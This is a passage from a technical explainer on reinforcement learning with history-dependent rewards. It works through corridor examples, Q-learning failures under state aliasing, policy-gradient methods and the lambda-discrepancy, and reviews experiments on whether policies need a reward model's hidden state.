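The best such policy averages 2.5 by storing a bit of memory in the environment. An agent that starts in T first pushes against the wall, which loses one step of reward but makes it pass through S at step 2 instead of step 1. The time at which the agent is in S therefore shows whether it has the key.

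If the reward were Markovian, the policy would not need to see the hidden state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a known result that for any policy with memory, there is a policy that sees only the state and the time and has the same probability of being in each state and taking each action there at each step. This second policy uses the average of the original policy's action probabilities in each state at each time. The two policies have the same expected return under a Markovian reward because that return depends only on the probability of each state and action at each step.

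With a non-Markovian reward, the same averaging can lower the return. In the random-start corridor, the optimal policy always goes right from S at step 1 if it has the key and left if it doesn't. The averaged policy goes each way half the time. It is in every cell exactly as often as the optimal policy, but some of its visits to T are without the key, and its average return is 2 instead of 3.

### A gap of 0.5 for risk-sensitive objectives

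Memory can also matter when each step's reward is Markovian but the agent cares about something other than the average total reward. A risk-sensitive agent maximises the expected value of U(G), where G is the total reward and the utility function U measures how much that total is worth to the agent. The total so far then acts as the hidden state. Lazzati and Metelli (*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, 2025) motivate this with a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble for €150. They expect most people to take the gamble if they have already won €1,000 and the sure money if they have won nothing.

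The best memoryless policy can reportedly fall short of the optimum by 0.5, even if it observes the time. In an example adapted from the original construction, an agent arrives in a state having already earned 0 or 1, with equal probability. The safe action adds 0.5, and the risky action adds 0 or 1 with equal probability. Totals of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have utilities of 0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.4, respectively.

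| Earned so far | Expected utility of safe | Expected utility of risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.2 |

An agent that sees only the state averages 2.2 whether it plays safe, takes the risk or chooses at random. An agent that also sees its earlier reward plays safe after 0 and takes the risk after 1, for an average of 2.7. Knowing the time doesn't help because the agent arrives at the same time in both cases. The utilities in the original proof give a gap of at most 0.45 because they can't exceed the number of steps, which is four. The numbers above require an episode of at least five steps.

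The gap depends on the scale of the utilities, so 0.5 means little by itself. Here the agent without memory loses about 19% of the achievable utility, while in the corridor the best memoryless policy loses about 71%.

A second example from the same paper is closer to Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's point. The agent chooses twice between a certain reward of 0.5 and a one-in-three chance of a reward of 1. Total rewards of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have utilities of 0, 0.15, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. Always playing safe gives an expected utility of 0.2, and always gambling gives 0.31. The best fixed probability of gambling, 9/16, gives 0.48. An agent that knows which step it is on can play safe once and gamble once, which gives 0.7. Lazzati and Metelli print lower values for the last two policies, 0.21 and 0.30, because of an error in one term, but the order of the two is the same.

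### Q-learning that sees only the cell

So far the question has been which policies exist. Whether an algorithm finds the best of them is a separate matter. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

The target contains another estimate, the value of the next state. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping, and it assumes that the value of the next state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

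Suppose the learner sees only the cell. It then treats S with the key and S without the key as one situation, which researchers call aliasing. For this calculation let γ be 0.9, and let the learner treat the end of an episode as an interruption, so that it values T as if the agent could stay there for ever. A left move from S earns nothing and leads to K. The best move from K earns nothing and leads back to S. The estimates therefore settle at

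Q(S, left) = γ max Q(K, ·) = γ² max Q(S, ·).

If Q(S, right) is positive, the maximum on the right-hand side is also positive. Q(S, left) is only 81% of that maximum, so the maximum must be Q(S, right). The greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, goes right and never fetches the key. Treating the last step as a true end would lower Q(S, left) further relative to the maximum.

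The learned value of going right depends on the training data. If the agent has the key in a fraction ρ of the data's visits to T, each step in T earns ρ on average, so the learner estimates the value of T as ρ/(1 − γ) = 10ρ and Q(S, right) as 9ρ.

| Training data | ρ | Q(S, left) | Q(S, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.25 | 1.79 | 2.21 |
| Optimal episodes | 1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Episodes that go straight to T | 0 | 0 | 0 |

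Even perfect demonstrations lead to a policy that earns nothing. In the middle row, 7.29 is the correct value of fetching the key from S, and 9 is the correct value of going to T when the agent already has the key. The learner compares these values as if they belonged to two options in the same situation.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah and colleagues, 2022) proves that Q-learning still converges when its state is not Markovian, given a fixed behaviour policy (the policy that collects the data) and some technical conditions. The limit is the solution of an MDP whose rewards and transitions are averages over the histories that the behaviour policy produces. Sinha and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that repeat in a cycle and emphasise that the limit depends on the behaviour policy. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, Q-learning converges to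 the same values under any behaviour policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

When the hidden state tracks the environment without influencing it, averaging over the hidden state changes the rewards but not the transitions. Q-learning in the corridor therefore solves an MDP with the correct transitions and a reward of ρ in T. Visiting K brings no benefit in that MDP, however much data the learner collects.

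Many algorithms learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that usually come from many earlier versions of the policy. The mix of transitions in the buffer determines ρ. As the policy changes and new episodes replace old ones, ρ changes too, and the learner's value estimates drift even though the environment and the reward model stay the same.

Chandak and colleagues also bound the error in the learned action values. If predictions from the agent's state differ from predictions based on the full history by at most ε in total variation (a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 to 1), the error is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 this is 100ε. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 10. The bound is therefore useful only when ε is below 0.1, which means the state must already be a nearly sufficient summary of the history. In the corridor,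 an agent that sees only its cell cannot predict whether T yields a reward of 0 or 1, so ε is at least 0.5 if the reward counts as part of the prediction.

### Why harmless rewards can still mislead learning

With delayed or telescoping rewards, the best policy needs no memory, but an algorithm that bootstraps may still fail to find it. In a two-step task, for example, the agent first chooses A or B. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing, but the reward model gives the reward one step late, when the environment state looks the same after either choice. If the agent chose A in 40% of the training episodes, the average reward in the second state is 0.4, and Q-learning gives both A and B a value of 0.4γ. The best policy is to choose A, but the learned values don't favor it over B.

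Telescoping rewards can cause worse errors. In the version of the corridor where T always gives a reward of 0.5, the agent gets 2 on first reaching K and loses 2 at the end if it has the key. Suppose Q-learning sees only the cell and trains on random moves, this time with no discount and a true end after step 5. The agent always gets the 2 in K, but it loses the 2 in whichever cell it occupies at the end, which is sometimes S or T. The average reward is now 0.46 for a step in K and 0.29 for a step in T.

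The learner values staying in K at 2.36 and staying in T at 1.5. Its greedy policy goes left and pushes against the wall in K until the episode ends. The true return is 2 − 2 = 0, whereas going right would have earned 2.5. The bonuses cancel along every actual episode, but not after the learner averages them separately for each cell.

If the learner received the hidden state as an input, it could associate the later deduction with the situations where the agent has the key. The value function used to train the policy may therefore need the hidden state even if the optimal policy does not, and a designer who checks only whether the optimal policy needs memory can miss this.

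### What policy gradients avoid

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. The simplest ones run whole episodes and use the actual returns, without estimates of later values, an approach called Monte Carlo. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's π(aₜ | sₜ) and the environment's P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Only the first kind depends on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of the expected return J is

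∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ ],

where Gₜ is the sum of rewards from step t onwards in an undiscounted task. The derivation places no condition on how the rewards arise. They can depend on the whole history, and the estimate is still correct on average.

In the corridor, the gradient with respect to p is 3 − 4p − 3p². It is positive below p ≈ 0.54 and negative above, so small enough steps along the true gradient lead to a return of 0.88, the highest possible for a memoryless policy that sees only the cell. Q-learning ends with a return of 0 on the same input.

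Telescoping bonuses don't bias the method either. In an undiscounted episode, they change Gₜ by −Φ(hₜ). The agent's action at step t cannot affect hₜ, so the change adds nothing to the gradient on average, though it can make individual estimates noisier.

Most policy-gradient methods also train a critic, a value function used to evaluate the policy's actions. A critic that sees only the environment state is harmless as a baseline, a number subtracted from the actual return to reduce noise, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action and its effect on the gradient averages to zero. But if the critic's estimate replaces the later part of the return, the errors from bootstrapping come back. PPO usually mixes the two approaches, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance.

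### The λ-discrepancy as a test for aliasing

The same parameter can be used to detect aliasing. TD(λ), a temporal-difference learning method, estimates values from a weighted average of short and long stretches of actual reward, each followed by a bootstrapped estimate. With λ = 0 it uses one step of reward and bootstraps the rest, while with λ = 1 it becomes a Monte Carlo method that uses the full return. If the state is Markovian, both settings lead to the same values. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference between the action values at two settings of λ and uses it as a sign that the state is missing information.

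As a small example, suppose the agent in the corridor goes left from S with probability 0.5 and right from K and T, with no discount and a true end after step 5. The table is shorter because it lists the value of each cell rather than of each action.

| Cell | TD with λ = 0 | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| S | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| T | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The two methods even rank different cells first. One-step TD ranks T first because it averages the rewards there over agents with and without the key. It bases K's value only on the value of S, which includes agents that never had the key. Monte Carlo ranks K first because it averages what agents earned after being in each cell, and agents that had been in K earned more afterwards.

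Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every MDP. They also prove that if any memoryless policy produces a nonzero discrepancy in a given task, almost all of them do, so testing a task doesn't require a special policy. These results concern the values that learning converges to. During training, two value functions can also differ because one or both are still inaccurate.

Some aliased tasks have no discrepancy under any policy. In the Parity Check task, the agent sees two colours in turn and must go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. A memoryless policy earns zero on average from every observation, so both methods estimate zero even though memory would help. Adding one bit of memory with a random update rule usually breaks the symmetry and reveals the problem.

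The discrepancy can also be positive when the best policy needs no memory. In the two-step task with the delayed reward, for example, Monte Carlo gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0, while one-step TD gives both the same value. A positive discrepancy therefore shows that the state is inadequate for predicting values, but not necessarily that the policy needs more information.

A discrepancy also doesn't show what is missing. In the corridor, part of it comes from hiding the key and part from hiding the time. If the learner sees the key but not the time, one-step TD gives T with the key a value of 2.33 and Monte Carlo gives it 1.86, because the value depends on how many steps remain. The difference disappears only when the learner sees the cell, the key and the time. Someone who adds a reward model's hidden state to the input and still finds a discrepancy should check for a hidden time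 limit before attributing it to the reward model.

The discrepancy can also serve as a training signal. Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent PPO agent two value networks with different settings of λ and trained its memory to reduce the difference between their estimates, alongside the usual objectives. The agent outperformed the ordinary recurrent agent on all four large tasks they tested, which show the agent only part of the state and include versions of Battleship and Pac-Man. In the largest version of RockSample, where a rover must find out which rocks are worth collecting, the ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that.

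## Experiments with and without the hidden state in the policy's input

Early and colleagues trained agents on five tasks whose rewards depend on the past, and the agents that saw only the environment state did poorly. Later results are harder to interpret because memoryless policies have done well on rewards from a model with memory, and in one experiment, adding a little history to the policy's input lowered most scores.

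### Five tasks whose rewards depend on the past

Four of the tasks take place in a square with sides of length 1, and the environment state is the agent's x and y position. The agent starts in one of two zones and earns its reward in a treasure zone. At each of 100 steps, it moves 0.1 in one of four directions or stays put, and random noise shifts it slightly. The fifth task adapts Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. Its state has eight numbers, such as height, speed and tilt, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps.

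| Task | Reward | True hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | −1 per step in the treasure zone up to step 50, then +1 | Number of steps so far |
| Moving | 1 per step in a treasure zone that slides left and right | Position and speed of the zone |
| Key | 1 per step in the treasure zone after a visit to the key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | The current charge, for each step in the treasure zone | Charge, which grows by 0.02 per step in the charging zone, up to 1 |
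| Lunar Lander | Reward for about 50 steps on the landing pad, then for taking off and hovering | Number of steps on the pad, up to 50 |

In Charger, the agent has to decide when to stop charging. If the trip to the treasure takes four steps, an agent that charges for n steps (up to 50) earns 0.02n(96 − n). The best choice is 48 steps, for a return of about 46. An agent that sees only its position cannot tell whether it has been charging for 5 steps or 48.

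A piece of code called a wrapper sits between the agent and the environment. At each step it updates the hidden state, computes the reward and appends the hidden state to the environment state. The hidden state in Early and colleagues' learned reward models had two components, so the policy's input grew from two numbers to four in the square and from eight to ten in Lunar Lander.

The wrapper handles all this, so the learning algorithms needed no changes. In the square, agents trained for 400 episodes with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. Lunar Lander has continuous engine controls, so its agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy alongside its value functions. They trained for 800 episodes. Early and colleagues kept the reward models frozen throughout and scored every agent's behaviour with the true reward, whatever reward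 the agent had trained on.

### Agents without the hidden state did poorly

Two groups of agents trained on the true reward, with ten repeats each. Only one group also received the true hidden state. Nothing else differed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the policy's input. The agents without the hidden state performed poorly. The paper plots medians and interquartile ranges but doesn't list the values, so readers have to estimate the size of the gap from the curves.

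Other agents trained on a learned reward and received the learned hidden state as input. With the best of the three reward model designs, they performed nearly as well as the agents that had the true reward and true hidden state, and they did better on Timer and Lunar Lander.

In Lunar Lander, agents with this design earned rewards of up to about 200 for hovering. Agents with either of the other two designs almost never earned any reward for hovering, although they learned to land and stay on the pad. Their input also included a learned hidden state, so including one is not enough. The hidden state has to contain the right information, and the learned reward has to encourage the right behaviour.

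### Why a learned hidden state beat the true one

Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden states were easier for the agents to use. They also found that the learned reward in Lunar Lander guided agents better than the true reward did. The true reward is the same everywhere in the hover zone, but the learned model gave more reward in the upper half, where a craft is less likely to drop out of the zone by accident. It also gave small rewards on the way up from the pad and small penalties near the edges of the screen, where an episode can end early.

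The scale of the inputs may be another reason, although the paper does not test this. In Timer and Lunar Lander, the true hidden state is a counter that runs to 100 or 50, while in the other tasks it never exceeds 1. Each element of an LSTM's output vector lies between −1 and 1. Neural networks often learn more slowly when one input is much larger than the rest, so an unscaled counter could have slowed learning for the agents that received it.

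The Lunar Lander result also depended on having agents that had already learned from the true reward. Random flying almost never produces a landing followed by a hover, so Early and colleagues trained the reward models on 9,762 trajectories from these agents. Such agents would not be available in a new task with no known reward.

### The missing runs

The experiments cover three of the six possible combinations of reward and input:

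| | True hidden state | Learned hidden state | No hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Tested | – | Tested |
| Learned reward | – | Tested | – |

No agent was trained on the learned reward without the reward model's hidden state in its input. Such a run would help someone who already has a recurrent reward model decide whether to show its hidden state to the policy. If the model is accurate, its reward depends on the past in much the same way as the true reward, so a similar gap is likely. The size of the gap could still differ, because a learned reward that guides the agent towards the goal might make up for some of the missing memory.

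The empty cells in the top row and the left column matter too. Training an agent with the true reward and the learned hidden state would show whether the advantage over the true hidden state comes from the input or from the reward. An agent in the square took 8 to 12 minutes to train, so ten repeats on four tasks would have taken only five to eight hours.

A policy that sees the time step instead of the hidden state would have been another useful baseline. In Timer and Moving, the hidden state depends only on the time, so this policy would have all the information it needs. It would probably do almost as well in Charger, because the agent can go straight to the charging zone and leave at a fixed step. The agents without the hidden state didn't see the time step either, so their poor results show that they needed some kind of memory, but not that they needed the reward model's.

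The Key task might not need memory. The key zone is directly below the treasure zone, and the paper describes the two starting zones as left-hand and right-hand. If both starting zones lie outside the vertical strip that contains the key and the treasure, a memoryless policy can succeed by heading for the key when it is outside the strip and heading up when it is inside. A DQN given only the position is unlikely to learn this rule because, as in the corridor, it gives no credit for visiting the key. Its replay buffer held 50,000 steps and a full run had 40,000, so its value estimates averaged over every episode, including the nearly random early ones. The poor result on Key may therefore reflect a weakness of Q-learning rather than a limit on what memoryless policies can do.

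The labels were synthetic. The reward models were frozen, so the agents never had to adapt to a hidden state whose meaning was changing.

### Memoryless policies on a reward with memory

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained policies without memory on non-Markovian rewards. Their reward model is a transformer that reads up to 100 recent steps and outputs a reward for the latest one. It learned from real human preferences, which the authors supplied themselves by watching pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots and choosing the better clip in each pair.

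Kim and colleagues trained their policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset without trying new actions in the environment. Both the policy and its value functions took only the current state as input. For comparison, they trained the same kind of policy on the benchmark's own task reward, on a memoryless reward model, and on an LSTM reward model that used Early and colleagues' best design.

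In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. Policies trained on the transformer's reward had a mean score of 49.35, compared with 58.79 for policies trained on the task reward, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On tasks where a robot has to hop or walk forward, the two means were almost equal, at 83.72 and 84.37.

This result seems at first to contradict Early and colleagues. Although the reward depends on the last 100 steps and the policy sees only one, the policy does nearly as well as a policy trained on the task reward.

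### Adding history to the input lowered most scores

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues added historical information to the inputs of the policy and the value functions. Here are the mean scores over four AntMaze datasets and four locomotion datasets, with eight runs on each:

| Training reward | Policy's input | AntMaze | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | State | 58.79 | 84.37 |
| Memoryless model | State | 20.16 | 62.43 |
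| LSTM | State | 24.29 | 70.98 |
| LSTM | State and history | 19.96 | 51.92 |
| Transformer | State | 49.35 | 83.72 |
| Transformer | State and history | 37.79 | 76.91 |

All four means fell. Of the 16 comparisons (eight datasets with two reward models each), the score fell in 12, rose in three and stayed at zero in one. Judging by the reported spread between runs, the transformer's fall on AntMaze is about five standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, and the LSTM's is about two. On one of the hopping datasets, the score rose for both models, from 68.96 to 79.84 with the transformer and from 38.63 to 55.80 with the LSTM, but scores on that dataset varied so much between runs that neither rise is strong evidence of an improvement.

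According to a footnote, the historical information was the reward that the model had predicted for the previous step. This single number carries much less information than the 99 earlier states and actions that the transformer may use to compute the next reward. The policy's input was therefore still not Markovian for the learned reward, and the experiment did not test the augmented state.

In the corridor, adding the previous reward to the policy's input would not raise the best return that a policy without a clock can achieve. An agent in S at step 0 has no previous reward, which counts as 0. When it returns to S at step 2 with the key, its previous reward is 0 again, because the trip to K earned nothing. The policy therefore gets the same input both times, although going left is correct only the first time. The transformer's rewards vary from step to step, so the previous one probably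 carries more information in AntMaze than in the corridor, but it could still leave out most of the relevant past.

The extra input being uninformative could account for scores failing to rise, but not for their fall. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to IQL's assumption that the task is Markovian and to its settings, which its developers tuned on that assumption. This is plausible, because even a harmless extra input changes the learning problem. The policy might also have learned to rely on patterns in the previous reward that held in the dataset but not in its own behaviour. Giving the same number as an extra input to a policy trained on the task reward would help test whether the learned reward's dependence on the past matters. If that policy's score fell by a similar amount, this dependence would have little to do with the fall. The appendix doesn't include this test, because it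 reports results only for the two learned rewards.

### The benchmarks may need no memory

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. In AntMaze, the task reward depends only on whether the robot is close enough to the goal. In the hopping and walking tasks, it depends on forward speed, effort and whether the robot is still upright. The current state and action contain almost everything that matters for these rewards, so a policy needs little or no memory to do well. Kim and colleagues also scored policies by the task reward rather than the learned reward, so a policy that ignored the past could earn less of the learned reward and still get the same score.

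The human judges may not have needed much memory either. They had instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen over or was heading away from the goal, and a robot's pose and direction of movement are largely visible in its current state.

A reward model can benefit from memory even when neither the judge nor the policy needs any. Kim and colleagues also saw a benefit with a scripted judge that compared clips by their total task reward, so its preferences came from a Markovian reward by construction. On AntMaze, the mean score was 50.00 with the transformer's reward and 26.31 with the memoryless model's. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer used the history to produce a reward that was easier to learn from.

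One of Kim and colleagues' demonstrations comes closer to requiring memory. They used 300 human comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump. They argue that the reward has to depend on the number of rotations, and an agent trained with a memoryless reward model failed to learn the trick. They do not mention giving the policy any extra input. The policy may not have needed to count rotations if the robot's height and speed indicated how much of the jump was left.

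The two papers are compatible because they used different kinds of tasks. Early and colleagues designed tasks in which past events change what the agent should do, and agents that could not see the hidden state did poorly. In the tasks Kim and colleagues used, past events probably have little effect on what the agent should do. A policy that does well on standard benchmarks without the hidden state might still fail at tasks where the order of events matters, such as when a robot has to fetch a tool before using it.

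### Policies that have to build their own memory

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compared a memoryless policy with five recurrent ones. The rewards were hand-written and did not come from a reward model, so each recurrent policy had to learn for itself what to remember. The study trained all the policies with PPO, using the same settings within each task and ten runs per condition.

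TinyReproduce is the task most like the corridor, because the reward for an action depends on something the agent saw earlier. The agent sees ten symbols, one at a time, and must then repeat them in reverse order. Its view never changes while it repeats them, and the first mistake ends the episode. In MemoryS13, the agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. In MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. The hidden path affects where the agent moves as well as its reward, so MysteryPath does not meet the watching-only condition.

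Some agents also received an exploration bonus, an extra reward for seeing something new within an episode. The table gives success rates with and without one of the study's two bonuses, but omits the bonus results for TinyReproduce, where the bonus made almost no difference. RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer types of recurrent network.

| Policy | TinyReproduce | MemoryS13 | MemoryS13 with bonus | MysteryPath | MysteryPath with bonus |
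|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| GRU | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The memoryless policy never did better than guessing, even when Malegaonkar and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the invisible path. With that added reward, its success rate was 0.05, while RetNet's success rate without the bonus rose from 0.16 to 0.75.

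However, having a memory was often not enough. On TinyReproduce, RetNet and Mamba-2 did no better or barely better than the memoryless policy. On MemoryS13, the GRU and the LSTM did only as well as guessing until they received the exploration bonus.

To find out why, Malegaonkar and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could identify the first object from the network's memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.93 for the GRU and 0.88 for the LSTM, even though both had trained without the bonus and failed the task. It scored at least 0.94 for networks with random weights. The policy's memory therefore held the information before training, but the policy had not learned to act on it. These scores come from only two runs per condition.

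A policy that receives a reward model's hidden state could have the same difficulty. In the corridor, the key affects the reward only when the agent reaches T with it. An agent that has never done so can't learn from its rewards to treat h = 1 differently from h = 0, so it needs enough exploration to learn how h affects the reward.

TinyReproduce could also show how much a policy gains when it doesn't have to build the memory itself. At every step, the simulator outputs the exact state of the task's reward machine. While the agent is watching, the state is the list of symbols so far, and afterwards it is the list of those still to be repeated. A policy with this list as an input would only have to copy the next symbol. Malegaonkar and colleagues provide the list for checking their theoretical analysis and do not report giving it to any agent.

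## Ways of giving the policy the memory, in training and in use

If the reward model's hidden state is deterministic, it depends only on earlier states and actions, which the policy can observe. A designer can therefore give the policy the hidden state as an input or let the policy build an equivalent memory of its own. Providing the hidden state makes learning easier, but the policy then needs part of the reward model even after training.

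### Handing over the hidden state

The simplest option is to append the reward model's hidden state to the policy's input, as Early and colleagues' wrapper did. The reward model has to update this state anyway to output rewards, so the only extra computation during training comes from the policy's longer input.

This option has the strongest guarantee, because the pair (s, h) is the state of the product MDP. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* for memories whose updates may be random. They call a memory ideal if its value and the current action determine both the reward and the probabilities of the next observation. A policy that reads only an ideal memory can earn as much reward as the best policy that reads the full history.

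Their proof takes any policy that uses the full history and averages its action probabilities over all histories that lead to the same memory value. Similar averaging lowered the return in the random-start corridor, but it doesn't with an ideal memory, because the same actions earn the same rewards after every history that leads to the same memory value.

To give the policy h, the designer needs access to the reward model's internals. If the reward model runs on someone else's server and returns only scores, the designer cannot get h and must use one of the other options.

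### Learning about every node from one step

A reward machine's current node can serve as the policy's extra input in the same way. Because there are only a few nodes, the learner can also work out what would have happened at each of them. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the learner goes through every node q, computes the reward r and the next node q′, and moves its estimate Q(s, q, a) towards

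r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, q′, a′).

The agent was at only one of these nodes, so researchers call the other updates counterfactual.

Suppose an agent in the corridor pushes against the wall in T without the key. The real update records a reward of 0 for (T, 0). The counterfactual update records a reward of 1 for (T, 1), so the agent learns that the key makes T valuable before ever holding it. This solves part of the exploration problem described in the last section.

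Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, show how much a learner can reduce its regret by using each observed transition at every node. Regret is the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. With O environment states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, the leading term of their regret bound is √(HOAT), ignoring constants and logarithms. A general algorithm that treats each pair of environment state and node as an unrelated state can do no better in the worst case than √(HQOAT), where Q is the number of nodes. With eight nodes, the second bound is about 2.8 times the first.

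The smaller bound applies only when T is at least H³O³A². For the corridor, that is 23,328 steps, or 3,888 episodes, far more than a simple learner would need. The result matters more for large automata than for small tasks.

Counterfactual updates depend on the watching-only condition. If the key also opened a locked door, an agent that failed to pass the door without the key would learn nothing about what happens when it has the key. The updates also need a list of nodes to iterate over, which an LSTM reward model doesn't have. A designer could borrow hidden vectors from other episodes, but Early and colleagues found that their hidden vectors also encoded the agent's position. A borrowed vector might therefore contradict the environment state, and the reward model's output for that pair could be meaningless.

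Lin and Zhang also allow the automaton to change nodes at random. In their warehouse example, a robot has to collect an item and deliver it, and there is a 20% chance that the item isn't ready. A policy therefore can't work out the current node from the robot's earlier states and actions alone, so their algorithm assumes that the agent observes the node directly.

### A policy that learns its own memory

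A recurrent policy doesn't need access to the reward model's hidden state. At each step, it takes the current observation, the previous action and sometimes the previous reward, then updates its own memory and outputs an action. Training passes the error back through the whole sequence of memory updates, so the network can learn to remember whatever raises the return.

In theory, a large enough network can approximate any policy that depends on the history. Ni and Eysenbach (2022) note in *Recurrent model-free RL can be a strong baseline for many POMDPs* that earlier studies often found such policies poor or unstable, but they argue that the implementations were at fault, not the idea. They gave the policy and the critic separate recurrent networks, which can keep gradients from growing out of control. This sometimes made the difference between learning nothing and solving a task almost perfectly.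 They also replaced PPO with algorithms that reuse old data, which greatly reduced the number of samples needed. The choice between an LSTM and a GRU mattered little, but the context length, the number of consecutive steps in each training sequence, was crucial.

With these changes, recurrent policies usually did at least as well as methods designed for particular kinds of hidden information, although results on two simulated robot tasks were mixed. They did better on Key-to-Door, for example, where the agent must pick up a key early on to open a door later. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) reports that separate networks seemed to be the best choice across domains, while the best context length depended on the problem.

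Developers usually train the policy on sequences of a fixed length but let it carry its memory through the whole episode when it acts, which makes context length hard to choose. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes this mismatch as unavoidable when the sequences are shorter than the episodes, though it usually does little harm. Longer sequences slow training and can make it less stable. In tests with contexts of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, longer contexts generally gave small improvements.

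The harm could be greater when the reward depends on a distant event. Suppose an agent collects a key 50 steps before it reaches the treasure, and each training sequence covers 32 steps and starts with an empty memory. No sequence then contains both events, so the network cannot learn from any single sequence that they are connected.

The policy may need less memory than the reward model. In the corridor, the reward model has to remember the key until the end of the episode, but the policy needs to remember only the previous cell. It goes right from S if it has just come from K and left if the episode has just begun, which earns the full 3. This stops working if moves can fail, because once an agent has been stuck in S for a step, its previous cell is S whether or not it has the key.

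A recurrent policy has to learn from rewards what the reward model has already learned from labelled trajectories. Malegaonkar and colleagues' experiments show that this learning can fail even when the memory contains the right information. When the reward model's hidden state is available, a recurrent policy is therefore harder to train than necessary, but it does not need the reward model later.

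### Treating memory updates as actions

Kar and colleagues learn the memory and the policy together, using only the reward. Their agent has an internal state z with finitely many possible values. At each step, the agent draws a new value of z from a learned update rule ν(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ), then draws an action from a learned policy φ(aₜ | zₜ). The environment and the reward may depend on the entire history.

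Their method, Agent State-Markov Policy Gradient (ASMPG), treats each memory update as if it were another action. The gradient therefore has the same form as for a memoryless policy, with an extra term for the memory update. For an undiscounted episode the theorem states that

∇J = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ( ∇log ν(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) + ∇log φ(aₜ | zₜ) ) ],

where J is the expected return and Gₜ is the sum of rewards from step t onwards. An update to the memory becomes more likely if high rewards tend to follow it. A single episode gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient.

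In the corridor, let z consist of the cell and one bit. The bit starts at 0, turns to 1 with probability q at each visit to K, and then stays at 1. Suppose the policy already goes left from S when the bit is 0 and right otherwise. The first visit to K sets the bit with probability q and leads to a return of 3. If that fails, the agent goes back to K and has one more chance, worth 1. The expected return is

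3q + (1 − q)q = 4q − q².

This rises all the way to q = 1, so the gradient teaches the memory to record the key.

In this example, the policy already knew how to use the bit. If the bit never turns on and the policy ignores it, a small change to either one alone has no effect. The policy then does best by going left with probability 0.54, which earns about 0.88. The gradient is zero at that point and close to zero nearby, so learning can stall. Kar and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps the learned probabilities away from 0 and 1. This helps here because even an unreliable bit gives the policy something to learn from.

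Their convergence theorem doesn't rule out such a point either. It guarantees that the average squared size of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K episodes, so the method approaches a policy that small changes don't improve, but which may not be the best one. The bound also grows by a factor of about 11 each time the episode length doubles.

Kar and colleagues compared ASMPG with two methods that train the memory to predict rewards and future observations. The five tasks included navigating a maze where several locations look alike, treating a patient with unobserved toxicity and drug resistance, and balancing a pole when the agent sees velocities but not positions. They trained each method for a million steps with ten random seeds. ASMPG had better learning curves on all five tasks, and the median of its runs' best evaluations was also the highest on all five. Using only the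 best evaluation from each run favours a method whose results fluctuate, and ASMPG's fluctuated more on some tasks.

All five tasks hide something that affects what the agent observes next, so the predictive methods had to model complicated dynamics. If the hidden state affects only the reward, the current observed state and action already determine the probabilities of the next observed state, and only the reward requires memory. Prediction should then be easier, and ASMPG's advantage might be smaller. The experiments also didn't include an ordinary recurrent policy or a policy given an ideal memory, so they don't show how much performance an agent loses by having to learn its memory.

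### Showing the hidden state only to the critic

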